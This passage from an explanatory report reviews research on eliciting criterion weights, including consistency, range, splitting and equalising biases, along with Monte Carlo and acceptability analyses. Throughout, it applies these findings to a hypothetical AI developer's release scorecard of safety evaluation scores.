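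Trade-off questions avoid asking people to state importance as a number, but people found it hard to answer them consistently. The researchers asked about every pair of criteria, which was more than they needed, to check whether the answers were consistent. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 means the answers allow any weights, the average score rose from 0.15 with three criteria to 0.29 with five. Only 36 of 373 people were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had said the criteria were equally important. Another 35 gave an answer that implied a weight of zero for a criterion they had chosen themselves.

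### How much of the disagreement is between methods

People also give different weights when they answer the same questions twice. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, collected weights from the same people on two occasions and applied both sets to simulated options. The two sets led to the same choice 88 percent of the time with direct rating, but only 74 percent of the time with point allocation.

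A follow-up, *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001), compared direct rating with two methods that fix one point on the scale. When people gave the most important criterion 100, as in swing weighting, their two sets of weights led to the same option 91 percent of the time. The figure was 87 percent for direct rating and 75 percent when people gave the least important criterion 10, as in SMART.

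Against this background, the job experiment's agreement of 80 to 86 percent between pairs of methods other than AHP looks better. The comparison is rough because the options differed, but some of the apparent disagreement between methods probably arises because people answer slightly differently each time. Asking the same executive again next week could therefore also reverse a developer's close decision. A check that compares methods without repeating any of them can't separate the effect of changing the method from this variation in people's answers.

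### One executive or a panel

Averaging over several people removes much of this noise. In *Does technique matter*, van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) asked 60 Dutch and Canadian students to weight 14 criteria for deciding which treatments a health system should pay for. Every student rated the criteria on a five-point scale, and each group of 15 also used a different second method. The researchers combined the weights with performance scores from an earlier study to calculate an overall value as a percentage of the maximum.

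| Method | Group mean | Lowest individual value | Highest individual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 46.6 | 38 | 59 |
| Five-point rating | 45.7 | 40 | 55 |
| Point allocation | 45.5 | 42 | 51 |
| Ranking | 45.4 | 42 | 49 |
| Best-worst scaling | 45.4 | 43 | 47 |
| Five-point rating, criteria in groups | 45.2 | 42 | 47 |

The group means are within 1.4 points of each other, while individuals using pairwise comparison differed by up to 21 points. That spread includes real differences in what the students valued, because it compares different people using one method. The correlation between each student's two sets of weights is better evidence that the method matters to an individual. It was only moderate, averaging 0.43 to 0.66, compared with 0.71 to 0.97 for group averages.

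Best-worst scaling and the grouped ratings had the smallest gaps between a student's highest and lowest weights, and also the narrowest ranges of values. A method that gives everyone nearly equal weights will give everyone nearly the same composite whatever they believe, so a narrow spread isn't proof of agreement.

Group means are stable partly because averaging reduces random variation. A weighted average is linear in the weights, so the composite under a panel's average weights equals the average of its members' composites. Random variation in the panel's composite therefore shrinks with the square root of the panel's size. For pairwise comparison, the individual values had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points around the mean of 46.6. If the threshold is 50 and the values follow a normal distribution, one person picked at random would pass the treatment about 27 percent of the time,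 the average of a five-person panel about 8 percent, and that of a 15-person panel about 1 percent.

But if the threshold is 46, even the panel of 15 would fail the treatment about a third of the time. A panel helps most when the composite under typical weights is not close to the threshold. It also helps only with differences that cancel out when the members' weights are averaged. Five executives at one company may share a view about how bad it would be to delay a release, and averaging their weights would not remove the effect of that view.

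This was a small pilot, and the students had no experience of such decisions. With only fifteen people per group, a single unusual student could have set either end of the range. The order of the questions also mattered, because with most methods students distinguished less between the criteria the second time they weighted them. Van Til and colleagues think that experienced decision-makers may have steadier views. They still conclude that the method has a negligible effect on group decisions but a real one on individual decisions, which is a reason not to leave a scorecard's weights to one executive.

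How a panel combines its members' answers can also decide the outcome. Suppose three members' weights give a model composites of 66, 66 and 60, and the release threshold is 65. Averaging the weights gives a composite of 64, so the model fails, although it would pass by two to one if the members voted.

Panels can also settle their weights by discussion. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* (Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker, 2018), a review of scoring models for rare-disease drugs, describes a pilot by Sussex and colleagues in which small groups each agreed on how to split 100 points among eight criteria. The groups then compared their weights, revised them if they wished, and accepted an average where differences remained. This produced agreement within each panel, but patient representatives still put more weight than the experts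 did on the daily lives of patients and carers, so the weights depended on the choice of panel.

The same review includes a Bulgarian model with two cut-offs that stakeholders agreed on. A drug with 70 points or more gets a positive recommendation, and one with 50 to 70 gets conditional reimbursement. A middle band like this makes a decision less sensitive to the method. If a developer released models conditionally between 60 and 70, the executive's two composites of 61.6 and 66.6 would lead to the same decision. The edges of the band are also thresholds, so the method could still change the decision for a model near 60 or 70.

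### Patients and experts

Studies with patients show a much larger effect, and it persists in group averages. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, tested both methods with 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. The criteria were five-year survival, extreme tiredness, lasting skin problems, hair loss and how patients received the treatment. In the discrete choice task, each patient made 12 choices between two treatments. In the swing task, patients ranked improvements in the criteria, then rated each improvement from 0 to 100, with the top-ranked one automatically given 100.

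Survival ranked first and tiredness second in both countries, under both discrete choice and swing weighting. But survival had 59 to 63 percent of the weight under discrete choice and only 31 to 33 percent under swing weighting. Agreement between the two rankings for individual patients was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In Italy, the method of treatment moved from last place under discrete choice to third under swing weighting.

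A gap this large would shift the composite by more than its distance from the threshold in most decisions. Suppose the AI model in the example had a biology score of 55 instead of 45, and the other four criteria shared the remaining weight equally. If biology had 60 percent of the weight, the composite would be 62.5 and the developer would hold the model. If biology had a third of the weight, the composite would be 67.5 and the model would pass.

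Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is that patients could give points to one improvement without taking them from another. To give survival 60 percent of the weight, a patient would have had to give the other four improvements an average of about 17 points out of 100, which may feel like dismissing them. Giving them about 50 each seems more natural, but it leaves survival with only a third of the weight. When the researchers later asked 14 of the Italian patients to divide a fixed 100 points, the weights moved closer to the discrete choice results. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that swing weighting forces trade-offs only when points are limited.

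The researchers also calculated weights from the swing rankings alone, ignoring the points. They used the rank-order centroid, a formula that converts a ranking into weights. This gave survival 42 to 43 percent of the weight. With five criteria, the formula always gives the top-ranked criterion about 46 percent, so it could not have matched the discrete choice result, however strongly patients felt.

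Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, found an even larger difference between methods when 459 Dutch people with diabetes weighted seven features of glucose monitors. Cost and precision came first and second under both methods. The most important feature had 14.9 times the weight of the least important under discrete choice, compared with 1.4 times under swing weighting. The published estimates imply that cost had about 53 percent of the weight under discrete choice and 17 percent under swing weighting.

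Some of that gap probably comes from the averaging. The swing weights for cost averaged 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so individuals must have differed a lot. When people have different favourites, averaging their weights pulls them towards equality, even if nobody thinks the criteria are equally important. The discrete choice weights came from the average strength of preference across the sample, which gives more influence to people with very strong views about cost. But over 55 percent of participants gave the same number of points to at least two features, so the swing task also seems to have made individuals' weights more equal.

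Both studies ran swing weighting online without a trained facilitator, although the method was designed to be led by one. A developer's panel would presumably have a facilitator. The diabetes patients found swing weighting harder than discrete choice, although analysts often recommend it as the simpler method. More of them also dropped out during it (165, compared with 101 during discrete choice).

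Experts have shown closer agreement. In *Prioritisation of food-borne parasites in Europe, 2016*, Bouwknegt, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2018) gathered 35 parasitologists to rank 25 parasites. They trained the experts in two weighting methods before collecting their weights. In what the study calls direct rating, the experts split 100 points among the criteria without considering the possible levels of each. In swing weighting, they compared scenarios in which one criterion was at its most serious level and the rest were at their least serious.

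The weight on the case-fatality ratio (the share of patients who die) differed most, at 0.15 under the first method and 0.22 under swing weighting. No other weight differed by more than 0.03. This is consistent with the experts thinking harder about deaths once they saw how high the scale went, but the study can't prove that this was the reason.

Bouwknegt and colleagues concluded that the choice of weights had a negligible influence on their priorities. Replacing the experts' weights with equal ones changed only the tenth place in the top ten, where liver flukes of the family Opisthorchiidae replaced the pork tapeworm. That is reassuring for a list of priorities, but a health agency that used equal weights and funded surveillance only for the top ten would have dropped the tapeworm. The shift of 0.07 between the two methods is also close to the 0.075 that eliminates the margin in the safety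 example. Changing the method could therefore reverse a close release decision, even with well-trained experts whose average weights look nearly the same under both methods.

### No true weight to check against

None of these experiments can show which method was right because, as van Til and colleagues point out, there is no measure of a "true" weight to compare the answers with. Researchers can test methods on questions that do have correct answers, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite an experiment of this kind in which AHP was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART. But there is no correct answer to check against when people are asked how much biological safety is worth relative to resistance to manipulation.

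Researchers judge the accuracy of weights indirectly, for example by checking whether people repeat their answers or whether the answers fit together. Inaccurate weights can pass either check. Someone who always answers in round tens will tend to repeat their answers, and someone who says everything is equally important will be perfectly consistent, as the trade-off results showed. A wide spread of weights isn't a sign of accuracy either, since the usual AHP scale produces one even when people choose mild wording.

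Asking people which method they like doesn't help much in choosing one. In the job experiment, people were about equally satisfied with the results of every method, even when the methods disagreed. Most of van Til's students preferred pairwise comparison to five-point ratings. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann, 2025), 123 people tried five methods. They gave the two simplest, point allocation and best-worst scaling, the lowest marks for letting them express what they wanted. People can reasonably reject a method they find too crude, but their approval of a method doesn't show that its weights match their values.

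Because no set of weights is the right answer, a developer has to justify the question it asks to get them. The weights in an average determine how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another, so the question should present the range of each criterion and make people give something up. This favours trade-off methods, discrete choice, or swing weighting with a facilitator who checks what the points imply. A facilitator could tell the executive in the example that, under their ratings, a 12.5-point gain on manipulation offsets a 10-point loss on biology, and ask whether they would accept that exchange.

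Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method to expose inconsistencies. For a release decision, the developer would calculate the composite score with each method's weights. If the model passes with all of them, the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. If it passes with some and fails with others, the developer needs a rule for deciding, and should write it before anyone sees the model's scores so that someone who wants the release can't pick the method that allows it.

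## Experiments on systematic errors in weights

A model that passes with every method's weights may still be passing because of an error the methods share. Researchers have no true weights to compare people's answers with, so they look for such errors by changing the question in ways that should either shift the weights by a known amount or leave them the same. If the answers don't change as expected, they contain an error.

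### Ignoring the range

If the gap between the worst and best results on a criterion narrows, the criterion should lose weight in proportion. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied this gap and found that people adjusted their weights too little. On their range sensitivity index, where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none, the average was 0.34, according to Monat. People did better when a regression inferred their weights from judgments of whole options than when they stated ratios between criteria directly.

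Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. The index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. He thought people pay more attention to the range when they have to compare an improvement on one criterion with an improvement on another.

Differences of this size can decide a release. Suppose the developer in the five-criterion example decides to give a safeguards score of zero to any model that refuses 60 percent or fewer of harmful requests. The model refuses 70 percent, so its safeguards score drops from 70 to 25. The scale now covers 40 percentage points instead of 100, so safeguards should have 0.4 times the weight of each other criterion. To keep the standard the same, the developer also lowers the threshold from 65 to 60.2.

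| Range sensitivity index | Safeguards weight relative to each other criterion | Composite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 1.00 | 59.0 | Hold |
| 0.12 (direct rating) | 0.93 | 59.5 | Hold |
| 0.34 (average for von Nitzsch and Weber) | 0.80 | 60.4 | Release |
| 0.62 (swing weighting) | 0.63 | 61.7 | Release |
| 1 (full adjustment) | 0.40 | 63.6 | Release |

The model should pass, but direct rating leaves too much weight on safeguards, so the developer withholds the model. The same error makes release more likely if the developer narrows the scale from the other end. If refusing 75 percent of requests earned full marks, the model's safeguards score would rise to 93, and too much weight on safeguards would then raise the composite.

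People may ignore the range they are given because they already have one in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested this explanation in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, after finding that people barely adjusted their weights to the range. It also fits six experiments by Beattie and Baron that Monat describes. People adjusted their weights substantially in only one of them, which used invented scales that they couldn't relate to anything they knew. If this explanation is right, people might adjust their weights better for AI tests, since few of them know what a normal score is on a test of laboratory protocols. But when von Nitzsch and Weber collected weights for the range that people found intuitive, those weights were no better than the others.

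Ignoring the range when setting weights can produce odd trade-offs in real decisions. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, analysed 61 published environmental and energy cases. In a wind farm case, one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. In another case, direct ratings had put a low weight on economic criteria, and two stakeholders were surprised when the most expensive option ranked first.

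Showing people the range may not be enough to correct this error. In the job experiment described in the previous section, there was no clear difference in weights between people who saw the ranges in their AHP questions and people who didn't. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, attributes this partly to the experiment's design.

Trade-off questions had the highest index, but they also have problems. Fischer found that they gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people trade-off questions about apartments. The weights depended on whether people compared the other criteria with the most important one or with the least important one. Combining both sets of comparisons reduced the effect.

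Monat tested fixed end points as a remedy. When his 42 participants used swing weights and scaled the cars against each other, six preferred the cheapest car to the next cheapest. None did when they used fixed end points and plain importance weights. Monat counts the six preferences as mistakes because the cheapest car saved only $100 and was no better on anything else. But it was only slightly worse, and some buyers would rather have the $100.

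### Splitting a criterion

Dividing a criterion into parts shouldn't change its total weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, using three objectives divided into a total of three, four, five or six criteria. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was specified in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options. The researchers attribute the effect to people noticing and recalling things more easily when they are spelled out.

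A developer that uses equal weights makes the same error even if it asks no one for weights. If it splits biology into three criteria that each score 45, biology's share of the weight rises from 0.20 to 0.43 and the composite falls from 68 to 61.4, so the developer holds the model. It would also hold the model if it split biology into only two criteria, which would lower the composite to 64.2. Splitting manipulation into three criteria that each score 85 would instead raise the composite to 72.9.

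Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, asked local residents and university students to weight criteria for regulating a lake and river system. For nearly all the residents, the total weight of a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it.

However, averages can exaggerate the problem. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, note that average weights across a large group tend towards equality, which favours the objective with the most parts. In one data set that Pöyhönen presents, people on average gave an objective about half of the weight when they judged it as a whole, but a total of 0.64 when they judged its four parts. One person in that group showed almost no bias, giving it 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts.

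In a later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it. Pöyhönen traces this to the habit also seen in the job experiment, of using numbers mainly to rank the criteria. Suppose an executive always scores criteria 10, 20, 30 and so on, from least to most important, and ranks biology highest of five. Biology gets 50 of the 150 points, or 33 percent. If the developer splits biology into three narrow tests, there are seven criteria and 280 points. The three tests together get 60 points (21 percent) if the executive ranks them lowest, and 180 points (64 percent) if the executive ranks them highest.

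Formulas that turn a ranking into weights can fail in this way even when the person doing the ranking is perfectly consistent. With five criteria, the rank-order centroid gives the top three about 46, 26 and 16 percent. Suppose those are exactly the executive's own weights and biology ranks first. If biology were split into three equal parts, each would be worth about 15 percent, so the executive would rank them third, fourth and fifth out of seven. The formula would then give biology a total of only 34 percent, down from 46.

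### Weights that are too even

People may also spread weight too evenly, which favours release when a model does very badly on the most important criterion and well on the rest. If a model scores 10 on biology and 90 on four other criteria, equal weights give it 74, above a threshold of 65. It fails only if biology has more than 31 percent of the weight.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and then don't move far enough towards what they actually value. In a simple version of this idea, with n criteria,

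stated weight = d/n + (1 − d) × intended weight,

where d is 0 if people state what they intend and 1 if they never leave equal weights. The same habit would cause splitting errors, because every new part starts with its own equal share.

In the five-criterion example, the biology-heavy weights that the executive intends give the model a score of 61.75, below the 65 needed to pass, so the executive should hold it. If d is 0.52 or more, the stated weights give at least 65 and the model passes. Jacobi and Hobbs built a model to estimate and correct such errors. But the correction needs a good estimate of d, because an analyst who overestimates it will make the differences between weights larger than the executive intended.

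Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, used a task with known answers. According to Sun and colleagues, students in the experiment using SMART and swing weighting underweighted the more important criteria and overweighted the less important ones.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five weighting methods on 146 students choosing a means of transport. SMART, swing weighting and point allocation produced more equalising bias, the tendency to give all criteria similar weights, than AHP or the best-worst method, in which people compare every criterion with the most and least important ones. Grouping the criteria into a hierarchy reduced the bias under all five methods. But AHP may have done better only because its usual scale spreads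 weights widely.

Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of equalising in practice. Across 96 sets of weights for the main objectives in ten cases, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. Only 5 percent of the sets had nearly equal weights. They suggest that students may give more equal weights because they have little interest in the decision.

That rules out a widespread habit of giving every objective the same weight, but the weights could still be too even. Someone who thinks one objective deserves 70 percent but gives it 43 percent has flattened their weights a lot, and would still count as evidence against equalising. The lung cancer patients may have done something similar under swing weighting, since they gave survival only about half the weight that their choices between treatments implied.

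### Choosing weights to get an answer

Someone who knows the scores can also choose weights that give the decision they want. The experiments on range, splitting and equalising weren't designed to measure this. Researchers could test it directly by asking people to set weights with and without knowing the scores, and by giving some of them a reason to want a particular result.

The field evidence is only indirect. Marttunen and colleagues note that stakeholders' weights usually follow the mission of the organisation they represent. In cases with both environmental and economic objectives, the environmental ones had an average weight of 0.38 and the economic ones 0.22, and few of the stakeholders would have had to pay for the projects. These weights could reflect self-interest, but they may also be sincere, since people who care about rivers tend to work for organisations that protect them.

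Arithmetic alone, without experiments, shows how easily someone could choose weights to get the decision they want. In the five-criterion example, keeping every weight within 0.06 of equal still allows any composite from 64.4 to 71.6, a range wide enough to determine the decision. They could also keep the weights equal and argue for dividing the criteria differently. Treating biology as one criterion gives 68 and treating it as three gives 61.4, and there are respectable reasons for either.

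The natural remedy is to fix the criteria, the end points and the weights before anyone sees the results. People need to know the range to give sensible weights, but if the scale runs from the worst tested model to the best, the range reveals some of the results. Fixed end points let them see the whole scale without knowing where the new model falls on it.

This protection is likely to weaken with each release. By the third or fourth version of a model, the people revising the scorecard know roughly where the model does badly, even if they haven't seen the latest scores. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping the old weights unless someone gives a written reason for changing them, and by publishing the composite under both the old and new weights.

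### Which errors remain after training

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised that experiments kept producing these errors while reports of real decisions never mentioned them. They suspected that practitioners were ignoring the risk. They repeated the original experiments on splitting and range, and reported that the errors became less common when people understood the method and knew about the errors. The groups were small, and Pöyhönen calls the findings "very preliminary" in her thesis.

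Hämäläinen and Alaja tested whether instruction and training could remove the splitting error. Most students avoided it, but nearly all the residents still made it. Even the students' success may not mean much, because people can make the totals match without thinking harder about what the criteria are worth. According to Marttunen and colleagues, some of the students treated the task as a calculation exercise in which the aim was to minimise the error.

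A developer's technical staff probably resemble the students more than the residents, so training might largely prevent splitting errors among them. Expecting the same from a panel that includes members of the public or outside stakeholders would be risky. Some range error is also likely to remain after training, since Fischer's participants fell well short of the full adjustment even with swing weighting and trade-off questions, which made the range explicit. Training also does not obviously prevent motivated weighting, and someone who understands the method well can manipulate it more easily.

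Sun and colleagues, summarising research on anchoring, say that educating people or asking them to reflect has often had limited effect, while changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. Changing how people are asked for weights may therefore work better than warning them. For example, the analyst could ask each trade-off question from both directions or check the answers as people give them.

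### Adding tests in one risk area

A developer worried about biological weapons will probably add more biology tests. If every test has its own weight in one long list, this is splitting, and biology gains weight whether or not anyone intended it. Training the panel won't help if the developer averages all the tests.

Setting the weight of each risk area first prevents an area from gaining weight just because it has more tests, but each test in an area with many tests then counts for less. Suppose biology has a weight of 0.20 and two tests, on which the model scores 30 and 60. The developer then adds four easier tests, and the model scores 80 on each. The biology average rises from 45 to 68, which raises the composite from 68 to 72.7, although the model is no safer.

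Marttunen and colleagues found this pattern in practice, where people almost always set weights area by area. In each of 23 cases, they compared the area with the most sub-criteria to the area with the fewest. In 71 percent of the 103 sets of weights, sub-criteria in the smaller area had the higher average weight. They call this the asymmetry bias. In about a third of the sets, the two areas had roughly equal total weights, as if people had ignored how many sub-criteria each one contained.

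That isn't always an error. If six biology tests all measure the same danger, biology should keep the total weight it had with two tests, but if the new tests cover dangers the old ones missed, it probably deserves more. We can't tell from the published weights which situation people were in, so 71 percent is better read as how often the pattern occurs than as how often people were wrong.

Long lists also tend to limit how much any one criterion can affect the total score. In the same cases, the highest weight averaged 0.40 when there were five criteria or fewer and 0.18 when there were more than 15. A model that scored zero on the most heavily weighted criterion and 90 on all the others would get 54 overall if that weight were 0.40, but 73.8 if it were 0.18. Marttunen and colleagues advise looking for ways to simplify any list of more than 15 criteria.

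They also describe analysts who hid the sub-criteria until people had weighted the main objectives, so that the amount of detail couldn't influence the weights. A developer could do the same by having people weight risk areas before they see the tests in each, then check the weights by comparing single tests across areas. If biology and manipulation each have a weight of 0.20, but biology has ten equally weighted tests and manipulation has one, then a 5-point gain on the manipulation test offsets a 50-point loss on any one biology test. An executive who wouldn't accept that trade for a particular test, such as one measuring help with making a virus more transmissible, should give that test more weight or its own veto.

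## Simulations that vary the weights

Since a developer can't be sure its weights are right, it can check how often other weights would lead to the same decision. An analyst draws many sets of weights at random, recalculates the composite with each set, and reports the shares that give "release" and "hold". This is a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates something from many random draws. With 10,000 draws, a share near 30 percent has a standard error of less than half a percentage point, so the number of draws is rarely a problem, and the rule for drawing the weights matters more.

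### One weight at a time, or all of them

The simplest version is the one-at-a-time check described earlier, which makes a decision look less sensitive than it is. In the five-criterion example, changing any one of the equal weights by up to half never stops the release. But 5.9 percent of the draws give "hold" if the analyst varies all five weights by up to half at once and rescales them to add up to 1.

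Both tests stay fairly close to equal weights. *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) uses a method that covers every possible set of weights and makes all sets equally likely. For five criteria, the computer draws four random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and uses the gaps from 0 through the sorted numbers to 1 as weights. If the numbers are 0.15, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.90, the weights are 0.15 for biology, 0.25 for cyber, 0.22 for autonomy, 0.28 for manipulation and 0.10 for safeguards. The example model then scores 70.15, so it passes.

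Over all such draws, 29.6 percent give "hold". This figure doesn't need a simulation, because there is an exact formula when all the scores are different. For n criteria and a threshold T,

share giving release = sum of (vᵢ − T)ⁿ⁻¹ / [product of (vᵢ − vⱼ) over all other criteria j],

where the sum covers only the criteria that score above T. In the example, safeguards, autonomy and manipulation contribute 0.017 − 1.446 + 2.133 = 0.704, so 70.4 percent of weight sets release the model.

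Now suppose people agree that biology counts at least as much as cyber, followed by safeguards, autonomy and manipulation in that order. The computer can use the same gaps but assign them by size, from the largest for biology to the smallest for manipulation. The draw above then gives the model a score of 63.5, which fails. Of all the draws that follow this order, 99.4 percent give "hold".

Agreeing on the order of the weights, without setting any numerical values, changes the result from mostly "release" to almost always "hold". Among weights in this order, only those close to equal give "release". Agreeing only that biology has the largest weight still raises the share giving "hold" to 86.5 percent.

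### Two neutral ways to draw weights

A simulation can make all weight sets equally likely, or it can draw a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each criterion and divide each number by the total. Both methods sound neutral, but the second tends to produce more even weights. *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2017) compares the two and points out that nobody can know which better describes what decision-makers have in mind. The table shows the share of draws that give "hold" in the example.

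| What people agree on | All weight sets equally likely | Separate numbers, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6% | 22.4% |
| Biology has the largest weight | 86.5% | 62.2% |
| The full order | 99.4% | 94.8% |

The choice of distribution is therefore a judgment about weights. Depending on which decision they wanted, an analyst could correctly report that 78 percent of random weights lead to releasing the model or that over 99 percent of weights in the agreed order lead to holding it. Neither figure is the probability that the decision is right, because nobody has shown that people's values are distributed the way the simulation draws weights.

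Assuming an agreed order for the weights is easier to defend than assuming nothing about them, provided that people do agree on it. But the order is subject to the errors described in the previous section. If splitting biology into three tests changes where people rank it, every set of weights drawn will be in the wrong order.

### Acceptability analysis

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) is a family of methods built on these simulations. For ranking problems, Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, describe two of its main outputs. The rank acceptability index is the probability that an option takes a given rank, and the pairwise winning index is the probability that one option beats another. There is also a variant for sorting options into classes, SMAA-TRI, which *Stochastic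 Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists. Sorting is closer to a release decision, where the equivalent index is

acceptability of release = sum of p(w) over all sampled weight sets w with V(w) ≥ T,

and p(w) is the probability that the analyst gives to each set. If all 10,000 sets are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0001.

SMAA can also work backwards from a decision to the weights that support it. The average of those weights is called the central weight vector, as *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) explains in an analysis of country rankings. For the example, with all weight sets equally likely, the rounded averages are:

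| Criterion | Average weight when the result is release | Average weight when the result is hold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Cyber | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Autonomy | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Manipulation | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The two columns are probably more useful to a panel than the 29.6 percent, because members can ask which column is closer to what they believe. Someone who wants to release the model but thinks biological weapons are the worst danger would have to explain why their weights don't resemble the right-hand column, which is close to the biology-heavy weights used earlier.

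The method's confidence factor measures how often each decision's central weights still produce that decision when other inputs are uncertain. If every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the central weights for "hold" give "hold" about 95 percent of the time, and those for "release" give "release" more than 99 percent of the time.

Analysts usually assume a uniform distribution of weights if they have no information about preferences, and sometimes a truncated normal distribution if they have some. Arcidiacono and colleagues instead infer the distribution from people's comparisons of options. Their method finds a reference set of weights that fits the comparisons, then assigns lower probability to sets further from it.

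Asking decision-makers about whole cases can reveal a lot about their weights. Suppose an executive says she would hold a model that scored 20 on biology and 90 on everything else. With a threshold of 65, her answer implies a biology weight above 0.357. If the analyst discards every draw with a lower biology weight, the share of draws that give "hold" for the example model rises from 29.6 to 92.3 percent. A careless answer could change the result just as much, so it would be sensible to ask her several such questions.

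A developer can also set bounds instead of choosing a distribution. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, studied how Sweden might eradicate an invasive crayfish when facts and values were in doubt. They put upper and lower limits on the probabilities and values of outcomes, and looked for options that did badly across the whole range. Several drastic options did, including draining the water and dredging, so managers could rule them out without settling on exact numbers.

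For a weighted average, checking the whole range takes very little work. If people have agreed on an order or on limits for each weight, the highest and lowest composites always occur at the extreme points of the allowed set. *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis* (Pape, 2020) describes checking these points as a standard way to find options that can be eliminated. With the full order in the example, the five extreme points put all the weight on biology or split it equally among the first two, three, four or five criteria. Their composites are 45, 52.5, 58.3, 63.75 and 68, respectively.

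Only equal weights produce a pass, but that is enough to make the decision formally dependent on the weights. Bounds don't show how likely each result is, so a developer would do well to report both the range of scores and the share of draws below the threshold. A range of 45 to 68 with 99.4 percent of draws below the threshold suggests a different discussion from the same range with half the draws below the threshold.

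### The case that weights matter little

Researchers have long argued that precise weights are hardly worth the effort. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) collected studies that predicted an outcome from several measures. One study predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten variables, such as test scores and peer ratings. Predictions made with the best-fitting weights correlated 0.69 with actual grades, but only 0.57 in cross-validation, which tests weights on data not used to fit them. Equal weights achieved a correlation of 0.60, and 10,000 sets of random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51. People's own predictions averaged 0.33.

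Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights somewhat away from the best ones give almost the same output. On this view, the important things are choosing the right measures and knowing whether higher or lower values of each are better.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, derived a limit on the loss from equal weights. He took k uncorrelated measures with the same variance and assumed that their true coefficients could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. He calculated that replacing them all with 0.5 would lose less than k/96 of the variance that the prediction explains. Stillwell and Edwards report that Laughlin found errors in this estimate in 1978. One error in the derivation is that Wainer uses 1/96 as the average square of an error equally likely to be anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, when the correct value is 1/48. With three measures, the expected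 loss is therefore about 6 percent of the variance instead of 3, which is still modest.

Other studies test whether knowing the order of the weights is enough. They simulate random options and "true" weights, then count how often a formula that turns the order into weights picks the option that is best under the true weights (the hit rate). They also measure how much value is lost when the formula picks another option. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, by Barron and Barrett (1996), compared such formulas and found that the rank-order centroid was the most accurate. For five criteria, it gives weights of about 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04.

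Sarabando and Dias ran 5,000 random problems for each of 15 combinations of criteria and options. The centroid's hit rate averaged 81.5 percent, and its choice was one of the two best options at least 90 percent of the time. Danielson and Ekenberg found centroid hit rates of 79 to 90 percent when all weight sets consistent with the ranking of criteria were equally likely. Equal weights had hit rates of only 46 to 73 percent, so these simulations don't support ignoring weights.

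They also partly assume their result. The centroid is the average of all the weight sets that respect the order, so it has an advantage when the simulation draws those sets with equal probability. When Danielson and Ekenberg instead drew separate numbers and rescaled them, the centroid's hit rate with 12 criteria and 12 options fell from 83.4 to 73.4 percent, while that of a rival formula, Simos, rose from 72.5 to 87.7 percent. The best formula depends on the same unprovable assumption about people's weights that changed the share of "hold" results above.

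Asking people how much more important one measure is than another, rather than only asking them to rank the measures, may still help even if their answers are imprecise. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgments that were right on average but contained random error. Under some conditions, weights based on ratio judgments did better than weights based on rankings. This result does not cover systematic errors, such as ignoring the range of scores on a measure, which would not average out.

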